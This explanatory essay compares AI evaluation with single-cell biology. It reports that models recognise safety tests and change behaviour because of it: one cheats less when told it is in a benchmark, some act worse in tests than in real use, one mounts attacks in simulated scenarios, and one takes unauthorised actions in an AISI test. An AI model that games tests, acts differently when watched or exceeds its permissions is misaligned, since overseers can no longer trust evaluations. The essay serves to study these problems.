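Single-cell sequencing can alter the cells it measures, because the warm enzymes used to separate them switch on stress genes. AI tests have a comparable problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

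How common this awareness appears depends heavily on the measure. Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2. They compared tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' or users' wishes, with real conversations and with simulated ones:

| Measure | Scheming tests | Real use | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 99.99% | 5.38% | 5.12% |
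| The model's reasoning discusses how others will oversee or grade its work | 61.87% | 0.12% | 0.076% |
| The model's reasoning explicitly says that it is in an evaluation | 26.80% | 0.018% | 0.007% |

The first measure shows only that the tests are recognisable, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and not that the model recognised them while taking them. A model can also recognise a test and behave no differently.

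In some cases, though, behaviour does change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that made cheating easy. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

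Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its results. Describing the evaluation's purpose shifted them substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

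The two findings may be compatible. The line peralice added revealed that there was a benchmark and what it measured, which gave Fable 5.2 a hint about the purpose. The models also came from different developers.

Hsu and Arnesen's result points to an important difference between a model's reaction to a test and stress in tissue. Stressed cells tend to switch on the same known genes whatever the researcher hopes to find, so analysts can look for those genes. A model's reaction depends on what the model infers the test is about and can make the results better or worse, and evaluators have no standard marker for it.

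Deployment simulation is the best available remedy because it uses real requests, and the table shows awareness close to that of real use. It is harder with agents, whose actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the results of the agents' tool calls. At first, another model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model the original records and a copy of the code, among other aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, about chance.

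Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In their replications, Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is weaker evidence, because the model might behave differently in real use.

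### One set of weights

Each cell type is a separate set of cells, so researchers can remove one type and leave the others. When they removed ionocytes from airway cultures, the current from active secretion stayed about the same. A model's runs all come from one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the AISI test of Mythos 5, the same weights produced the 9 runs with unauthorised actions and the 34 without, so Anthropic cannot remove the part of the model responsible for the unauthorised actions the way a biologist can remove a cell type.

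Retraining to fix one failure can therefore change other behaviour. A model trained to flatter less might also begin to criticise good work. Xu and Wu found reliable losses as well as gains in every model upgrade they examined. In the data from Williams and colleagues, the real rates of 11 out of 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. People's requests also changed over that period, so the new weights may not explain all of the difference.

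The contrast is smaller if one compares a model's weights with a genome instead of a cell. One set of weights produces different outputs for different requests, much as cells with the same genes express different ones. An inherited fault in *CFTR* affects both ionocytes and secretory cells. In this comparison, retraining a model resembles changing a gene in every cell of the body.

Developers can also add safeguards outside the model's weights, such as a program that blocks certain requests. These work more like a treatment aimed at one cell type. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. A safeguard that correctly identifies harmful requests leaves all others unaffected, but identifying them can be hard when harmless requests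 look very similar.

Even with this change, runs differ from cells because they don't multiply. The primed melanoma cells mattered because they survived and multiplied. A rare failure among runs becomes more common only if the requests or the model change, as can happen when a developer trains the model on the failed run's output.

### What is easier to study in a model

Sequencing usually destroys the cell, so a biologist who sequences a melanoma cell before treatment cannot learn whether that cell would have survived the drug and has to compare groups of similar cells instead. In *What is a cell type?*, Fleck, Camp and Treutlein (2023) argue that cell atlases should next chart how human cells in laboratory models respond to deliberate changes. Those experiments will still have to compare treated cells with other, untreated ones.

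An evaluator can repeat a run from the same starting point as often as the budget allows. In the flattery example, the evaluator could return to the fifth reply of one conversation and generate the rest 50 times. The evaluator could then generate another 50 continuations from the same point with a single change, such as removing the user's remark that the plan represents years of work. If the average final score falls from 65 to 45, that remark caused much of the flattery in this conversation. The experiment with Fable 5.2 used the same approach, with one added line as the change.

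Researchers with access to the weights can also read and change a model's internal activity. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the features, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that the model had misbehaved less because it recognised the test, though part of the increase may have come from suppressing the features disrupting the model in other ways.

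Outsiders usually cannot do this with commercial models, and developers can retire a model before anyone finishes studying it. Repetition is also less reliable when the original conditions are copied poorly, as the poor forecast for calculator hacking shows.
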